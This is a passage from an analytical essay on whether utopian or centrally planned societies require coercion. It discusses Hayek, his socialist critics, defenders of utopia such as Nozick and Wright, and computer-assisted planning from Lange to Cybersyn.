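Officials have to enforce the plan, which can mean punishing a manager who hid steel to keep his housing project going, or moving families who do not want to move. Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* argues that decent people will avoid such posts, while for others "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". Hayek cites an American economist who thought a person who disliked power was about as likely to run a collectivist state as a very tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation.

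Hayek's examples here are the Gestapo, the concentration camps and the propaganda ministry. Cruelty certainly helped careers in these institutions, but they existed because the regime was already repressive. An office that allocates steel might attract dull engineers rather than cruel people. The point about bad people therefore does more to explain why a repressive system gets worse than how one begins. Caldwell draws attention to an earlier stage in Hayek's account, when democracy still exists but people are tired of delay and turn to whoever seems strong enough "to get things done". That does bear on how repression begins, though it requires a public already impatient with parliament.

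This part of the argument concerns the character of the people in charge, so replacing the officials with a computer would affect it more directly than the others. Somebody would still have to tell the computer how to weigh competing needs, such as how many flats to give up for a hospital.

Finally, the board has to manage opinion. People work badly for a plan they think is wrong, so they must come to regard its goals as their own. If the board has favoured hospitals because it believes the housing shortage will soon ease, anyone who publishes figures showing that the shortage is growing weakens support for the plan, even among people who share the board's values. Hayek concludes that facts as well as values become official doctrine. He quotes a report by Sidney and Beatrice Webb, two British socialists who admired the Soviet Union, that people in a Russian enterprise treated any public doubt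 about the plan, while work was under way, as disloyalty or even treason. He also mentions an official campaign to end "the neutrality of chess", and asks readers to guess whether it was German or Russian.

The government Kolakowski describes lies because it has promised to end conflict and cannot. The planning board Hayek describes has made no such promise, but it manipulates people because it needs them to cooperate with decisions that they did not make and that it cannot show to be right. Ordinary governments face a milder form of this problem whenever they raise a tax, yet most tolerate hostile newspapers. Hayek would say they can do so because the rest of the economy carries on without government approval.

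### Planning without a perfect society

The voters in this story wanted homes and hospital beds, and Popper regarded the lack of such things as exactly the kind of evil a government should fight. Nobody was trying to build a perfect society. Popper's utopian is dangerous because he has fixed his goal and will not let others change it, whereas Hayek's planners get into trouble because they have no common goal and must act as though they had one. Giving up utopian blueprints is therefore not enough to prevent coercion. A government could fight one evil at a time, as Popper advised, and still end up with the coercion Hayek warned of if it fought them by taking over the whole economy.

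Hayek's argument gives little reason to expect coercion in a group of idealists, even one with a very detailed blueprint, if its members can leave and find work outside. It supports the claim that a fully planned society needs coercion to keep going, and it would apply just as well to a planned economy that made no utopian promises. Hayek does, however, call democratic socialism "the great utopia of the last few generations", and he opens a chapter with the poet Hölderlin's remark that men have made the state a hell by trying to make it their heaven.

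### The socialists who shared the fear

Hayek dedicated *The Road to Serfdom* to "the socialists of all parties", many of whom had already worried that central planning could lead to coercion. *The Socialists’ Hypotheses and The Road to Serfdom* (Benzecry, Jensen and Smith, 2025) examines the writings of the people he was arguing with. The British economist Henry Dickinson wrote in 1939 that in irresponsible hands a planned economy could become "the greatest tyranny that the world has ever seen". Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who worked out how a socialist economy might use markets, wanted people to choose their own jobs and purchases. Otherwise, they wrote in 1944, administrators would control "the most personal and intimate aspects of human life". James Meade, who called himself a liberal-socialist, saw a threat to personal freedom in state ownership of the means of production. William Beveridge,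 who had moved away from his early socialism, doubted in a 1935 lecture that anyone could set up a government capable of socialism without risking essential liberties.

Their remedies varied. Lange and Lerner would have kept some private ownership to protect democracy. Dickinson thought planners should make freedom the purpose of the plan, but this would offer little protection if they had other aims.

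Benzecry and colleagues conclude that Hayek turned an existing fear into a definite account of how planning undermines democracy. Their selection limits what one can infer about socialists in general, because they chose people Hayek was answering and left out Richard Tawney and Sidney Webb, in whose work they found too little on the subject. The Labour leader Clement Attlee dismissed the worry, saying that socialists rejected dictatorship.

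Most people who saw the danger but still wanted planning thought private industry was the greater threat. They believed that ownership under capitalism was bound to concentrate in fewer and fewer hands, and that the owners would turn their wealth into political power. Hugh Dalton, a Labour politician and economist, called political democracy "only half-alive" in a society with such unequal wealth. Lange argued in 1937 that regulation would not help, because firms would put their effort into influencing the regulators, until "the best lobbyist becomes the most successful business leader". Laski concluded that a country must sooner or later give up either capitalism or democracy. If that is right, refusing to plan leaves power concentrated among a few unelected owners, whereas voters can at least remove a government.

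Hayek denied the premise because he thought large firms owed their dominance mainly to government policies that restricted competition, which a government could change. In the *Reader's Digest* condensed version of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1945) argued that a planning board would have more power than company directors have between them, because bringing scattered powers together under one plan creates a far greater power than existed before. A millionaire employer, he wrote, has much less power over him than the lowest-ranking official who can decide whether he is allowed to live and work.

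That comparison is convincing for a worker with several possible employers, but less so in a town with one mine, where the owner also chooses the magistrate. Hayek himself says that a person facing a monopolist is at the monopolist's mercy. So the disagreement depends largely on the empirical question of whether competition lasts when the state protects it. If a few trusts were bound to end up controlling industry, much of what Hayek says about the board would apply to them too.

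### Wootton and Durbin reply

The British economist Barbara Wootton defended planning in a 1945 book. She accepted that most socialists wanted public ownership because they feared concentrated private interests, but she thought planners could deal with those interests by issuing state directives to owners while leaving industry in private hands. She did not want to nationalise everything on principle. She wrote that the smoothest way to public ownership was through "the demonstrated failure of private enterprise", and that a programme of socialisation "for its own sake" would provoke the bitterest opposition.

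Under Wootton's proposal, the owner would keep the steelworks, but the state would tell him how much steel to sell to hospitals. The carpenter could still choose between employers because the state would not be the only one, which weakens Hayek's argument at its strongest point. Hayek could reply that an owner who must follow directives on output, prices and hiring owns his works only in name, so Wootton's proposal answers him only if the directives are few. Wootton also continued to cite particular successes of Soviet planning, though she admitted that "the insecurity of civil freedoms" there made it hard to judge the system as a whole.

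Evan Durbin, a Labour economist and a colleague of Hayek's, reviewed *The Road to Serfdom* in the *Economic Journal* in 1945. He conceded that a comprehensive plan covering production, consumption and labour "could only be fettered upon us by dictatorship and terror", but said that socialists like himself did not want one. By planning they meant "a principle of administration and not an inflexible budget of production". *The Freedom of the Prices* (Makovi, 2016) quotes this definition in order to answer it. Under Durbin's proposal, public corporations would make the decisions that shareholders then made, and would answer to a supreme economic authority that depended on a freely elected parliament.

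If Durbin is right about what planning means, parliament never has to vote on tonnages, and the deadlock that starts Hayek's argument need not occur. The steel corporation can send more steel to hospitals this year and more to housing next year. But it still needs discretion, arguably more than a board with a fixed plan. Hayek had already argued, against the sociologist Karl Mannheim, that parliament cannot control officials whose aims it has not agreed. Durbin adds another authority between parliament and the officials, but this does not seem to remove the difficulty.

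He put more trust in political habits. In a 1940 book he had argued that democracy depends on an unspoken promise between the parties not to persecute each other, and he thought Germany had lacked the necessary tolerance and self-restraint. He thought only historical evidence could settle whether democracy could survive the move to socialism. He cited the Reform Act of 1832 and later extensions of the vote in Britain to show that privileged groups could give way without bloodshed. These are reasonable examples of peaceful change, but none of them is evidence of what happens once a government is running a planned economy.

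In 1947 the Labour government restored some power to direct labour, which Hayek could count as confirmation that planning leads to coercion. Durbin could point out that Britain had kept and extended its political democracy over the same years.

Makovi thinks this kind of answer misses what mattered most to Hayek, who wrote that democracy is "essentially a means". On Makovi's reading, Hayek's main complaint is that planning directly takes away people's own choices, whatever happens to elections. It is true almost by definition that planners make decisions people would otherwise make for themselves, and this applies in some degree to every regulation. Durbin's evidence bears only on the separate claim that planning leads to dictatorship, which is the claim that made Hayek's book alarming.

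### Central planning or the welfare state?

In June 2010 *The Road to Serfdom* reached number one on Amazon after the American television host Glenn Beck recommended it. The economists Andrew Farrant and Edward McPhail asked whether it deserved the attention. According to Caldwell, they read Hayek as arguing that any attempt to create a welfare state leads to totalitarianism. On this reading Hayek was wrong, because Western Europe has had high taxes and generous welfare for decades without losing its political freedoms. The economist Paul Samuelson had made the same point in 1964, remarking that Scandinavia seemed freer and more tolerant than America and that he was still waiting for the predicted loss of liberty.

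Caldwell, who edits Hayek's collected works, replies that the book attacks state ownership of the means of production, which the Labour Party had endorsed at its 1942 conference. He thinks Hayek criticised the welfare state only later, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), where he described a slow, unintended drift towards central control. Farrant and McPhail answer that Hayek's later writings applied his 1944 arguments to the welfare state. They add that if Caldwell is right, the book concerns a form of socialism that no longer exists and has little relevance today.

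The text supports Caldwell on welfare itself. Hayek says that a country as rich as Britain could guarantee everyone enough food, shelter and clothing without endangering freedom. He finds the case for state help with insurance against sickness and accident "very strong". In the *Reader's Digest* version, he adds that limits on working hours and an extensive system of social services are fully compatible with competition. But he opposes protecting particular groups' incomes by fixing prices or keeping others out of a trade.

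Yet the same book also makes claims that apply to much more than full socialism. Hayek writes that once a government has interfered with the market "beyond a certain degree", it will have to extend its controls until they cover everything. He also argues that because German public authorities directly controlled the use of 53 per cent of the national income in 1928, they indirectly controlled almost the whole economic life of the nation. A large welfare state could come close to that percentage. Farrant and McPhail are wrong to treat the welfare state as Hayek's main target, but their criticism of these passages is plausible.

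Caldwell admits that nobody can test the central argument directly, since no country has voted for complete nationalisation and then tried to remain a democracy. He cites the Soviet Union, the East Bloc, North Korea and Cuba as support for Hayek's claims about the effects of planning. These examples are weaker support than he suggests because, as he acknowledges, the regimes did not come to power through democratic elections, so they cannot show that planning destroys a working democracy.

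The claim that controls spread is easier to check, and post-war Britain fits it poorly. After 1945 the government nationalised more industries and kept many wartime price controls. It also kept the ban on taking currency out of the country, the kind of measure Hayek had called a decisive advance towards totalitarianism. Caldwell says enthusiasm for a planned society then faded fairly quickly, as people learned what life under Stalin was like. Hayek could say that Britain had not gone beyond the "certain degree" at which controls become impossible to stop, but he never says where that point lies.

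## The argument that utopias need not be coercive

Hayek thought a planned economy could become coercive even without a utopian aim. A utopia might also exist without coercion, and several writers have argued that Popper and his allies mistook a danger of some utopias for a feature of all of them. Some of these writers defend only the practice of describing ideal societies, while others defend particular ways of living in one.

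### Who the better life is for

Sargent accepts that communism and fascism turned into dystopias. He thinks this usually happens when people come to hope for a better life only for their own group and treat everyone else as outsiders whom they may neglect, harm or kill. His main example is the Americas, where colonies produced utopias for the colonists and dystopias for the colonised. In 1537 Pope Paul III felt the need to declare that the Indians were human. Sargent's utopians of that period also include Bartolomé de Las Casas and Vasco de Quiroga, who wanted a world that treated indigenous peoples as human beings worthy of respect.

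The victims Popper describes were supposed to enjoy the ideal society but changed their minds about it, while those Sargent describes were never supposed to enjoy it. Settlers with no blueprint could still drive out the people living in a valley by taking it over one farm at a time. But the two dangers can combine. Sargent notes that groups have often excluded people who used to be insiders, and a government with a fixed plan has an obvious motive for doing this to its critics.

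Sargent also replies to Talmon, who wrote that utopians rely on reason alone, that different people each claim their own reason is the only valid one, and that the dispute then has to be settled by force. Sargent finds this just as true if "reason" is replaced with "faith and tradition". He blames the coercion on certainty, which people can have with or without a utopia.

Sargent answers the charge that utopias never change by comparing a written utopia to a photograph, which shows one moment in the life of a society with a past and a future. The critic Northrop Frye complained that most utopias have safeguards against radical alteration. Sargent finds this unsurprising, since people who have finally got something to work will want to protect it. Many ordinary constitutions are hard to amend for the same reason. But somebody has to decide which changes are radical, and they may decide that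 letting the carpenter choose her own job is one of them. Sargent's belief that most utopias are not repressive also rests on what their authors wanted, and a government could use the same book for a different purpose.

### Goodwin's reply to the liberals

In *Utopia Defended Against the Liberals*, the political theorist Barbara Goodwin (1980) argued that liberal critics object more to how utopians think than to any particular proposal. Liberals like Popper trust trial and error, but utopians cannot rely on it, because evidence about the present society does not show what people would be like in a very different one. They have to start from a theory of human nature and derive institutions from it. Liberals see this as dogma, and they expect dogma to lead to coercion.

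Goodwin denies that sincere belief in a utopia must lead to coercion. People should not act against their sincere beliefs, but they have no duty to make others share them. If strong belief carried that duty, liberals could not hold strong beliefs. Goodwin also looks at how utopians have hoped to bring about their societies. Some, such as Babeuf and Marx, favoured violent revolution, but most looked to other means, including model communities, education, enlightened lawgivers, distant colonies and the appeal of the idea itself. She finds no necessary link between utopian thought and coercive means.

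This is a good answer to Talmon, who thought certainty leads to force. Popper's argument is harder to answer this way, because it depends on how long the project lasts and not on what a belief requires of the believer. Goodwin's survey also covers what utopian writers recommended, which is only indirect evidence of what their followers would do if they had an army.

Critics also say that people would never live in a utopia willingly. Goodwin replies that these critics assume everyone shares their tastes and has as much to lose as they do. A landowner and a labourer with no property will not feel the same about common ownership. Every social reform displeases somebody, and governments enforce reforms by law. She writes that utopians need no more force than the liberal founders of the welfare state did. She thinks it unreasonable to hold utopians alone to the Pareto standard, under which a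 change is acceptable only if it leaves nobody worse off.

She is right that the same standard should apply to everyone. Her comparison with the welfare state is more doubtful, because the amount of force depends on how much a society demands. A pension scheme takes part of the carpenter's wages but leaves her trade and flat up to her, while the city with the job-assigning computer decides both.

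Goodwin then makes a damaging concession. Utopians often ignore what people say they want because they believe a bad society has distorted those wishes. Goodwin reasons that if this is so, people need education to discover their real interests, and it even becomes necessary to impose those interests on them to speed up the learning. This is very close to what Talmon had warned about. When the carpenter says she would rather be a carpenter, the planner can reply that she would prefer the laundry if she had grown up in a better city, and he can dismiss any other objection of hers in the same way.

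Goodwin cites the political theorist Stankiewicz, who thought that an absolute standard becomes oppressive when individuals have no public way to challenge it. She answers that most utopians have set out their reasoning for others to examine. But the carpenter needs a procedure through which she could challenge the planner's reasons and win, as well as a chance to read them.

Other parts of the article have the same weakness. Goodwin says that most utopias would do without a legal system and rely on the goodwill of rulers and ruled, an assumption she thinks nobody can conclusively attack or defend. A citizen who depends on her ruler's goodwill is dominated in Pettit's sense. Goodwin also argues that as resources become scarcer, one person's gain becomes another's loss, so people should accept an authority's allocations if they are just. Her 1980 article answers the liberal complaint that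 utopian thinking leaves no room for free choice mainly by saying that markets restrict choice too. Markets do restrict a carpenter who cannot find work, but that does not make it harmless to give one authority control of all the jobs. Goodwin returned to the complaint two years later in *The ‘Authoritarian’ Nature of Utopia*.

### Is it undemocratic to describe an ideal society?

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, among the best-known opponents of blueprints, wanted a socialist society but thought socialists should not describe it in detail. Leopold's *On Marxian Utopophobia* examines their reasons. The writers they called utopian socialists had described their plans in great detail. Fourier gave hour-by-hour work schedules for different members of his communities, and Robert Owen laid down divorce procedures with cooling-off periods. Marx refused to write recipes for the "cook-shops of the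 future". Engels would say little about relations between the sexes under socialism, because a new generation would settle the matter and "will not care a damn about what we today think they should do".

Several commentators find in such remarks an argument that blueprints are undemocratic. Leopold reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. It is undemocratic to limit people's ability to determine their own lives.
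2. A detailed plan of a future society limits that ability.
3. Such a plan is therefore undemocratic and, to that extent, undesirable.

Leopold rejects the second step. Drawing up a plan does not brainwash anyone or take away any of their options. If other people read it, find it convincing and act on it, they are still determining their own lives. He compares a utopia to a guidebook. A guidebook writer may insist that no trip to Paris is complete without the Eiffel Tower, but a tourist who is afraid of heights can ignore the advice. Fourier wanted people to follow his instructions to the letter, while Owen was more willing to let later generations work things out. But even Fourier's readers could treat his book as suggestions.

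Leopold is right about descriptions, but the guidebook comparison works less well when the government that publishes the plan also runs the schools and employs all the builders. Citizens cannot then easily treat the plan as a suggestion. Even so, the threat to democracy in that case comes from the government's power, and would be just as great without a detailed plan.

Detail can even help democracy. If the parties in the steel example had published their figures for flats and hospital beds, voters could have argued about them before the election. The carpenter could have learned from a full description of the city's job program that it might send her to a laundry.

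Marx also had an objection about knowledge. In 1881 he told the Dutch socialist Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis that what a socialist government should do first would depend on circumstances nobody could yet know. One could not solve an equation, he said, "that does not comprise within its terms the elements of its solution". Leopold agrees that nobody can predict such things accurately, but he argues that plans can be useful without being accurate. People plan where they want to be in fifteen years, and those plans help even if somebody dies or a job comes up, provided people are willing to change them. Popper could accept this, since he objected to plans that nobody may change.

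### Utopias that nobody means to build

Levitas separates utopia even further from building a society. In *Utopia as Method* (2013), she treats it as a way of thinking about society, which she calls its imaginary reconstitution. It involves identifying the picture of a good society implied by existing policies, asking what kind of people a society needs or produces, and describing alternative institutions so that others can criticise them. If a minister promises to get everyone into work, for example, one could ask whether her good society has a place for a man who looks after his mother. The answers are provisional, and anyone can propose better ones.

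Even an unpleasant utopia can be valuable when used like this. Widmer thinks Plato's authoritarian republic has mostly served liberty, because it provoked writers from More to Popper into answering it. He also points out that Hayek, who attacked utopian planning, later designed a new kind of legislature and called it a "Utopia".

Jacoby, whose account of Berlin and Arendt was disputed by Hiruta, would have utopians give up detailed designs. His *Picture Imperfect* (2005) contrasts blueprint utopians, who settle everything down to the seating at meals, with what he calls iconoclastic utopians. The iconoclasts, among them the German philosopher Ernst Bloch, hoped for a far better society but would not say exactly what it would look like. Jacoby connects their reluctance with the Jewish prohibition on images of God. *Politics, Ideology and Utopia* quotes an objection to utopias that helps explain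 the appeal of leaving the design open. According to this objection, the "creation has already taken place" in a utopia, so people can be creative only about the means, not the end.

An iconoclastic utopian has no fixed design to protect, so Popper's argument barely applies to her. But a hope without details is easy to misuse, because a leader can claim to be fulfilling it and nobody can use the text to prove him wrong. Kolakowski's example of a dangerous ideal, fraternity, is also very vague. Iconoclastic utopias are too vague to meet Sargent's definition as well, so defending only them means abandoning most of what people have called utopias.

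### Nozick's framework

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) wanted people to be able to live in detailed utopias without forcing anyone else to join them. For most of the book, he argues that no state can be justified if it does more than a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. In the last chapter, he uses a thought experiment to arrive at the same kind of state.

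Nozick asks what a world would have to be like for everyone to stay in it. In his thought experiment, you can imagine any world you would like to live in and fill it with any people you like, including people who have never existed. Everyone in it has the same power, so anyone who would prefer a different world can imagine one and move there, and so can the people in that world. You may leave your own world too. A world continues without those who have left, though some worlds will empty almost at once.

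He calls a world an association if all its inhabitants are free to leave for any other association they can imagine. If some of them are not free to leave, he calls it an "east-berlin". An association is stable when none of its members can imagine another that they would prefer and believe would also be stable.

One condition for stability can be written down exactly. Let *A* be the members of an association, and let *u*ᵢ(*A*) be how well off member *i* is in it. If *A* is stable, it contains no smaller group *S* for which

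*u*ᵢ(*S*) > *u*ᵢ(*A*) for every member *i* of *S*.

If a group could do better by leaving, its members would leave and set up on their own. Game theorists say that an outcome is in the "core" when no group can improve on it by leaving.

Suppose ten people grow 100 sacks of grain a year. The founder takes 46 sacks, and the other nine get six each. Without him they would grow 88 sacks, or nearly ten each, so they leave. The founder can keep them only if he takes no more than 12 sacks, which is the amount his presence adds to the harvest. No member of a stable association can exploit the others, because they would do better without him. In this example, the freedom to leave is enough to protect the members, even though they have no vote and no bill of rights.

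In the real world, Nozick's proposal becomes a society of many communities, which people may found, join if the members will have them, and leave. He doubts that one kind of life would be best for both Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor. The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be. Members may share all their property or accept strict rules about work and dress that the state could not rightly impose on them. Nozick says the framework has room for utopians who try to persuade everyone to adopt one pattern of life, and for those who only want their pattern to exist somewhere, but not for those who would force it on everyone. If the carpenter's city were one of these communities, she could leave and look for another.

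### Leaving, growing up and keeping the gates open

In the thought experiment, people lose nothing by leaving. Nozick acknowledges that real people have to find out about other communities and pay to move. In the grain example, suppose each of the nine followers would lose the equivalent of three sacks a year by leaving. They would then accept as little as 6.8 sacks each, so the founder could take up to 39 sacks instead of 12. In general, if each of *n* followers would lose *c* by leaving, the founder can take up to his own contribution plus *n* × *c*.

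A founder can therefore benefit from making it hard to leave. He might keep the savings of anyone who goes, or forbid relatives to write to them. Members could still leave, but either rule would give him more power over those who stay. The right to leave also doesn't guarantee admission to another community. A dissatisfied member of an imaginary world can imagine willing companions, but in the real world a sick sixty-year-old carpenter may find that no community will accept her.

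Nozick also believed that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. If so, a community could presumably ask its recruits to sign away the right to leave, and the state, in enforcing the contract, would bring back anyone who ran away. A framework that guaranteed exit would have to refuse to enforce such agreements.

Children are a harder problem because they have not agreed to anything. Nozick says that someone must make sure they know what other ways of life exist, but he sees that their own community may not want them to hear about, for example, a sexually free community a hundred miles away. If the framework requires every community to teach about the others, it forces some parents to act against their convictions. If it does not, a community can raise children who are free to leave but do not know of anywhere else to live. Compulsory lessons seem much the smaller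 evil, even though they involve some coercion.

Someone also has to stop communities from invading each other, settle their disputes and protect people who want to leave. Nozick gives these tasks to a central authority. He does not try to work out its best form, and for ways to control it he refers to the existing literature on federations and on checks and balances. This leaves a large gap, because an authority strong enough to make every community let people leave is also strong enough to keep them in. Being able to leave a community protects people from its founder, but it does not protect them from the central authority, because they cannot leave the framework itself.

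The framework is therefore compulsory even if no community in it is. Nozick would say that the only thing it forbids is imposing on others, but it also enforces a system of property, which will suit a landowner better than someone who arrives with nothing. Earlier in the book, he answers a similar charge, that the minimal state is not neutral, by saying that critics still have to ask whether its rules can be justified independently. That is a fair reply, but it means that anyone who rejects his theory of property has a reason to reject the framework too.

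### Real utopias

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright wanted people to be able to live differently without having to move away. His *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010) examines existing institutions that work partly by the principles of a better society. His examples include the worker-owned Mondragón cooperatives in Spain and the city of Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents' assemblies helped decide how to spend the city budget. He asks whether an alternative is desirable, whether it would work without defeating its own purpose, and whether people could get there from where they are now.

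Wright doubts that a sudden break with the old society would produce a better one. He puts more hope in building new institutions in the gaps left by existing ones, and in reforms that solve a problem for the powerful while giving ordinary people more control. In the carpenter's city, a few dozen workers might start a cooperative whose members choose their own jobs. Others can copy it if it works, and if it fails, the workers lose some money but the rest of the city carries on.

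This is close to Popper's piecemeal reform, although Wright hoped that such changes would in time take people beyond capitalism. Each step should be worth taking even if the next one never comes, so Popper's argument against utopianism does not apply. But a cooperative surrounded by ordinary firms may stay small or come to resemble them, and a different society could take a very long time to arrive.

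His proposals are not all voluntary. Anyone can decline to join a cooperative, but a city budget binds residents who never went to an assembly, and they have to pay their taxes. Like people who lose an ordinary vote, they can argue, organise and try to reverse the decision next year.

### What is left of the case against blueprints

These replies refute the claim that utopias are inherently coercive and show that describing one in detail does not harm anyone. Popper's argument still applies to a government that imposes one plan on a whole population and will not let people change the plan, leave, or vote it out of office. Sargent, Leopold and Wright do not want to defend such a government. Goodwin comes closest to defending one when she allows planners to impose people's real interests on them even if they do not recognise those interests.

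Voluntary utopias are not necessarily the only ones that escape the objection. Nozick holds that they are, but even he needs a central authority that nobody can opt out of. Goodwin's comparison with the welfare state suggests another possibility, a utopia that a country adopts by ordinary legislation. It would force some people to do things they dislike, as every state does. How bad this is depends on how much the laws demand and whether people can repeal them. Supporters would have to accept that a utopia people can repeal may never be completed.

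The carpenter's city does not meet this condition, because its founders made the computer's decisions final. Even if she is free to leave, she cannot challenge her assignment while she stays.

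## The argument that computers make planning possible without command

A planned economy might need far fewer orders than the carpenter's city. One argument for this traces much of the coercion in Soviet planning to shortages of information and goods. A ministry that did not know how much a factory could produce set a target anyway and punished the manager for missing it. The manager hid spare capacity and hoarded materials to protect himself, which made the ministry's figures even less reliable. Shops ran out of goods, so officials rationed them and the police hunted black marketeers. If a computer could draw up a consistent plan and keep the shops full, there would be much less reason for these orders and penalties. Monthly Review's *Democracy, Planning, and Big Data* calls the choice between planning and freedom "an ideological construct" and argues that big data weakens Hayek's claim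 that only a market can regulate a complex economy.

The argument depends on whether computers can supply what the planners lacked. Economists began a version of this dispute before computers existed.

### Calculating without a market

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not make rational decisions about production. A farmer living alone can choose between more pasture and more hunting because he can see what each would require and produce. A planner building a railway must choose among countless combinations of steel, concrete and labour, and needs a common unit to compare their costs. Market prices provide one. But if the state owns every steelworks and quarry, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices and the planner cannot tell which railway would be cheapest. Mises rejected hours of labour as the unit because they leave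 out the natural resources used and treat all labour as alike.

Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that the planning board could set the prices itself. It would start with any set of prices and tell managers to treat them as given. If people wanted more timber than there was, the board would raise its price, and if timber piled up, the board would lower it. The board would not need to know why carpenters wanted more timber, and it would not have to order anyone to use less. Lange's scheme needs very little command because it uses prices, not because it uses computers.

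*Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) describes two histories of the debate. In the older one, Hayek retreated from Mises's claim that planning was impossible to the claim that it involved too many equations, and Lange then showed how planners could avoid solving them. In the newer one, which the economist Don Lavoie set out in 1985, Lange missed the point, because he showed how to find the right prices when techniques and tastes do not change, while Mises and Hayek were asking how an economy adjusts when both keep changing. On Lavoie's reading, planners cannot write down the right equations, so a faster computer would not help them.

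Lange thought computers had strengthened his case. In his 1967 essay "The Computer and the Market", he wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old and slow computing device. As the market adjusts prices by trial and error, it also changes people's incomes, and those who lose may resist. A computer can try out thousands of sets of prices without making anyone poorer. The set it settles on will still make some people poorer, though, and they may learn of it only once the board has decided. Lange still saw a use for markets, because he thought that some problems might be too large for any computer and that planners should check their forecasts of consumer demand against actual sales.

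A proof that no algorithm could solve the planner's problem would count heavily against Lange. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) puts Mises's theory of action into formal logic but leaves to future research whether any algorithm could solve that problem.

### A plan for two goods

Suppose an economy makes only steel and electricity. Each unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 units of electricity. Each unit of electricity uses up 0.3 units of steel and 0.1 units of electricity. People want 100 units of steel for flats and hospitals and 40 units of electricity for their homes, which economists call final demand. Total output has to be larger than this, because the steelworks and power stations use some of it themselves. If *x*₁ is the output of steel and *x*₂ the output of electricity, then

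*x*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 100

*x*₂ = 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 40

The solution is 170 units of steel and 120 of electricity. The steelworks use 34 units of the steel and the power stations use 36, which leaves 100. The steelworks use 68 units of the electricity and the power stations use 12, which leaves 40. A computer can also reach these totals by repeated approximation. It starts with 100 and 40 and adds the inputs needed to make them, which gives 132 and 84. It then works out the inputs needed for those totals and adds them to the original 100 and 40, which gives 151.6 and 101.2. With each repetition, the figures rise closer to 170 and 120. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method, called input-output analysis, and many governments now publish input-output tables.

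The calculation takes the 100 and the 40 as given. They could come from a vote, from last year's sales or from a dictator. If people wanted 90 units of steel and 60 of electricity instead, the same equations would give outputs of 165 and 140, but they would not show which plan was better. They also do not divide the 100 units of steel between flats and hospitals, which is the kind of decision that caused trouble for Hayek's planning board.

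The plan also needs workers. If a unit of steel takes four hours of direct work and a unit of electricity takes three, the plan needs 4 × 170 + 3 × 120 = 1,040 hours. Including the work that went into the inputs, each unit of steel for final use takes eight hours and each unit of electricity takes six.

A worker refuses the 40-hour post that the plan assigns her. The city could accept five fewer units of steel for building, raise the pay until somebody else takes the post, or threaten to stop her food. The equations are compatible with all three responses.

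### Planning by labour time

Cottrell, an economist, and Cockshott, a computer scientist, proposed using hours of labour as the common unit that Mises said planners needed. They first had to answer the objection that a real economy has too many goods for planners to calculate the labour each one requires. By one estimate, the Soviet economy had about ten million distinct products. Solving the equations directly would have taken a supercomputer of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years, and repeated approximation would have taken about three years. But most products need few inputs. If the average is a hundred, and the computer stores only the inputs each product uses, the time falls to about 17 minutes.

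In their scheme, people vote on how much labour should go to investment, to public services and to personal consumption. Workers receive certificates for the hours they work, minus taxes, and spend them on consumer goods. The certificates do not circulate like money, and nobody can use them to hire workers or buy a factory. Each product carries a label with its labour content. If a chair takes six hours to make but sells out so fast that the marketing authority raises its price to nine hours, the planners increase production. They cut production of anything that sells for little relative to its labour content.

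Shoppers are therefore largely free to choose what they buy, but the labour calculation does not determine who does which job. If every hour earned the same certificate, the city could not use higher pay to attract workers to an unpopular laundry. It would need shorter hours, a rota or orders. Hayek had pointed out the same difficulty with guaranteed incomes.

The 17 minutes also exclude the time needed to collect the data. Cottrell and Cockshott suggested collecting it by linking cheap computers in every enterprise, each with a spreadsheet of what the enterprise uses and makes. They point out that Soviet planners could not have worked in this much detail, since the country's first input-output model, built in 1960, covered only 157 products. The Soviet record is therefore not a fair test of their proposal. Even so, the managers who fill in the spreadsheets may gain by exaggerating what they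 need, as Soviet managers did.

### OGAS and Cybersyn

The Soviet Union considered building such a network. In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national system for managing the economy, later known by its Russian initials, OGAS. It was to connect a main computer centre in Moscow with about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. The statistical office, the planning agency and the ministries all had an interest in who would run it. The finance minister opposed the plan, and in 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, declined to approve the full network. Individual ministries built their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data.

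The history of OGAS can't show whether a working network would have made Soviet planning less coercive, but it does cast doubt on the idea that planners were short of information mainly because they lacked computers. Officials had reasons to keep figures from one another, since control of the figures gave them power. To that extent, the command system was a cause of the information shortage as well as a response to it.

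Chile got further with Project Cybersyn. In 1971 Salvador Allende's elected socialist government, which was nationalising many firms, hired the British management consultant Stafford Beer. His team used telex machines to connect state-run factories with a computer in Santiago, under the state development corporation. A program checked the factories' reports for unusual figures, and a factory had a set time to deal with a problem before the alert went to a higher level. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes Cybersyn as a feedback system in which people still made the decisions, and says it did not prove that anyone could centrally optimise a national economy.

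This design left more to the factories than Soviet planning did, but that freedom depended on a waiting time that officials could change, and a later government could have cut it to zero. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the network's telex lines to find working trucks and direct supplies. This made the strike less effective, though it did not force the strikers to drive.

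*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) calls Cybersyn the closest a partly automated planning system has come to operating, though only parts of it ran. The new rulers dismantled it after General Pinochet's 1973 coup. Its end is therefore little evidence of whether the method worked, but it shows that a planning system depends on whoever controls the state.

### The knowledge problem

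Hayek argued in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" that the real difficulty was collecting the data. The facts an economy runs on, he wrote, are never "given" to a single mind. Many are local and short-lived, such as which lorry is leaving town half-empty this afternoon. Others are hard to put into words, as when a carpenter knows from the feel of a board that it will warp. Prices let people use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a sawmill burns down, the price of oak rises, and joiners who never heard of the fire switch to pine.

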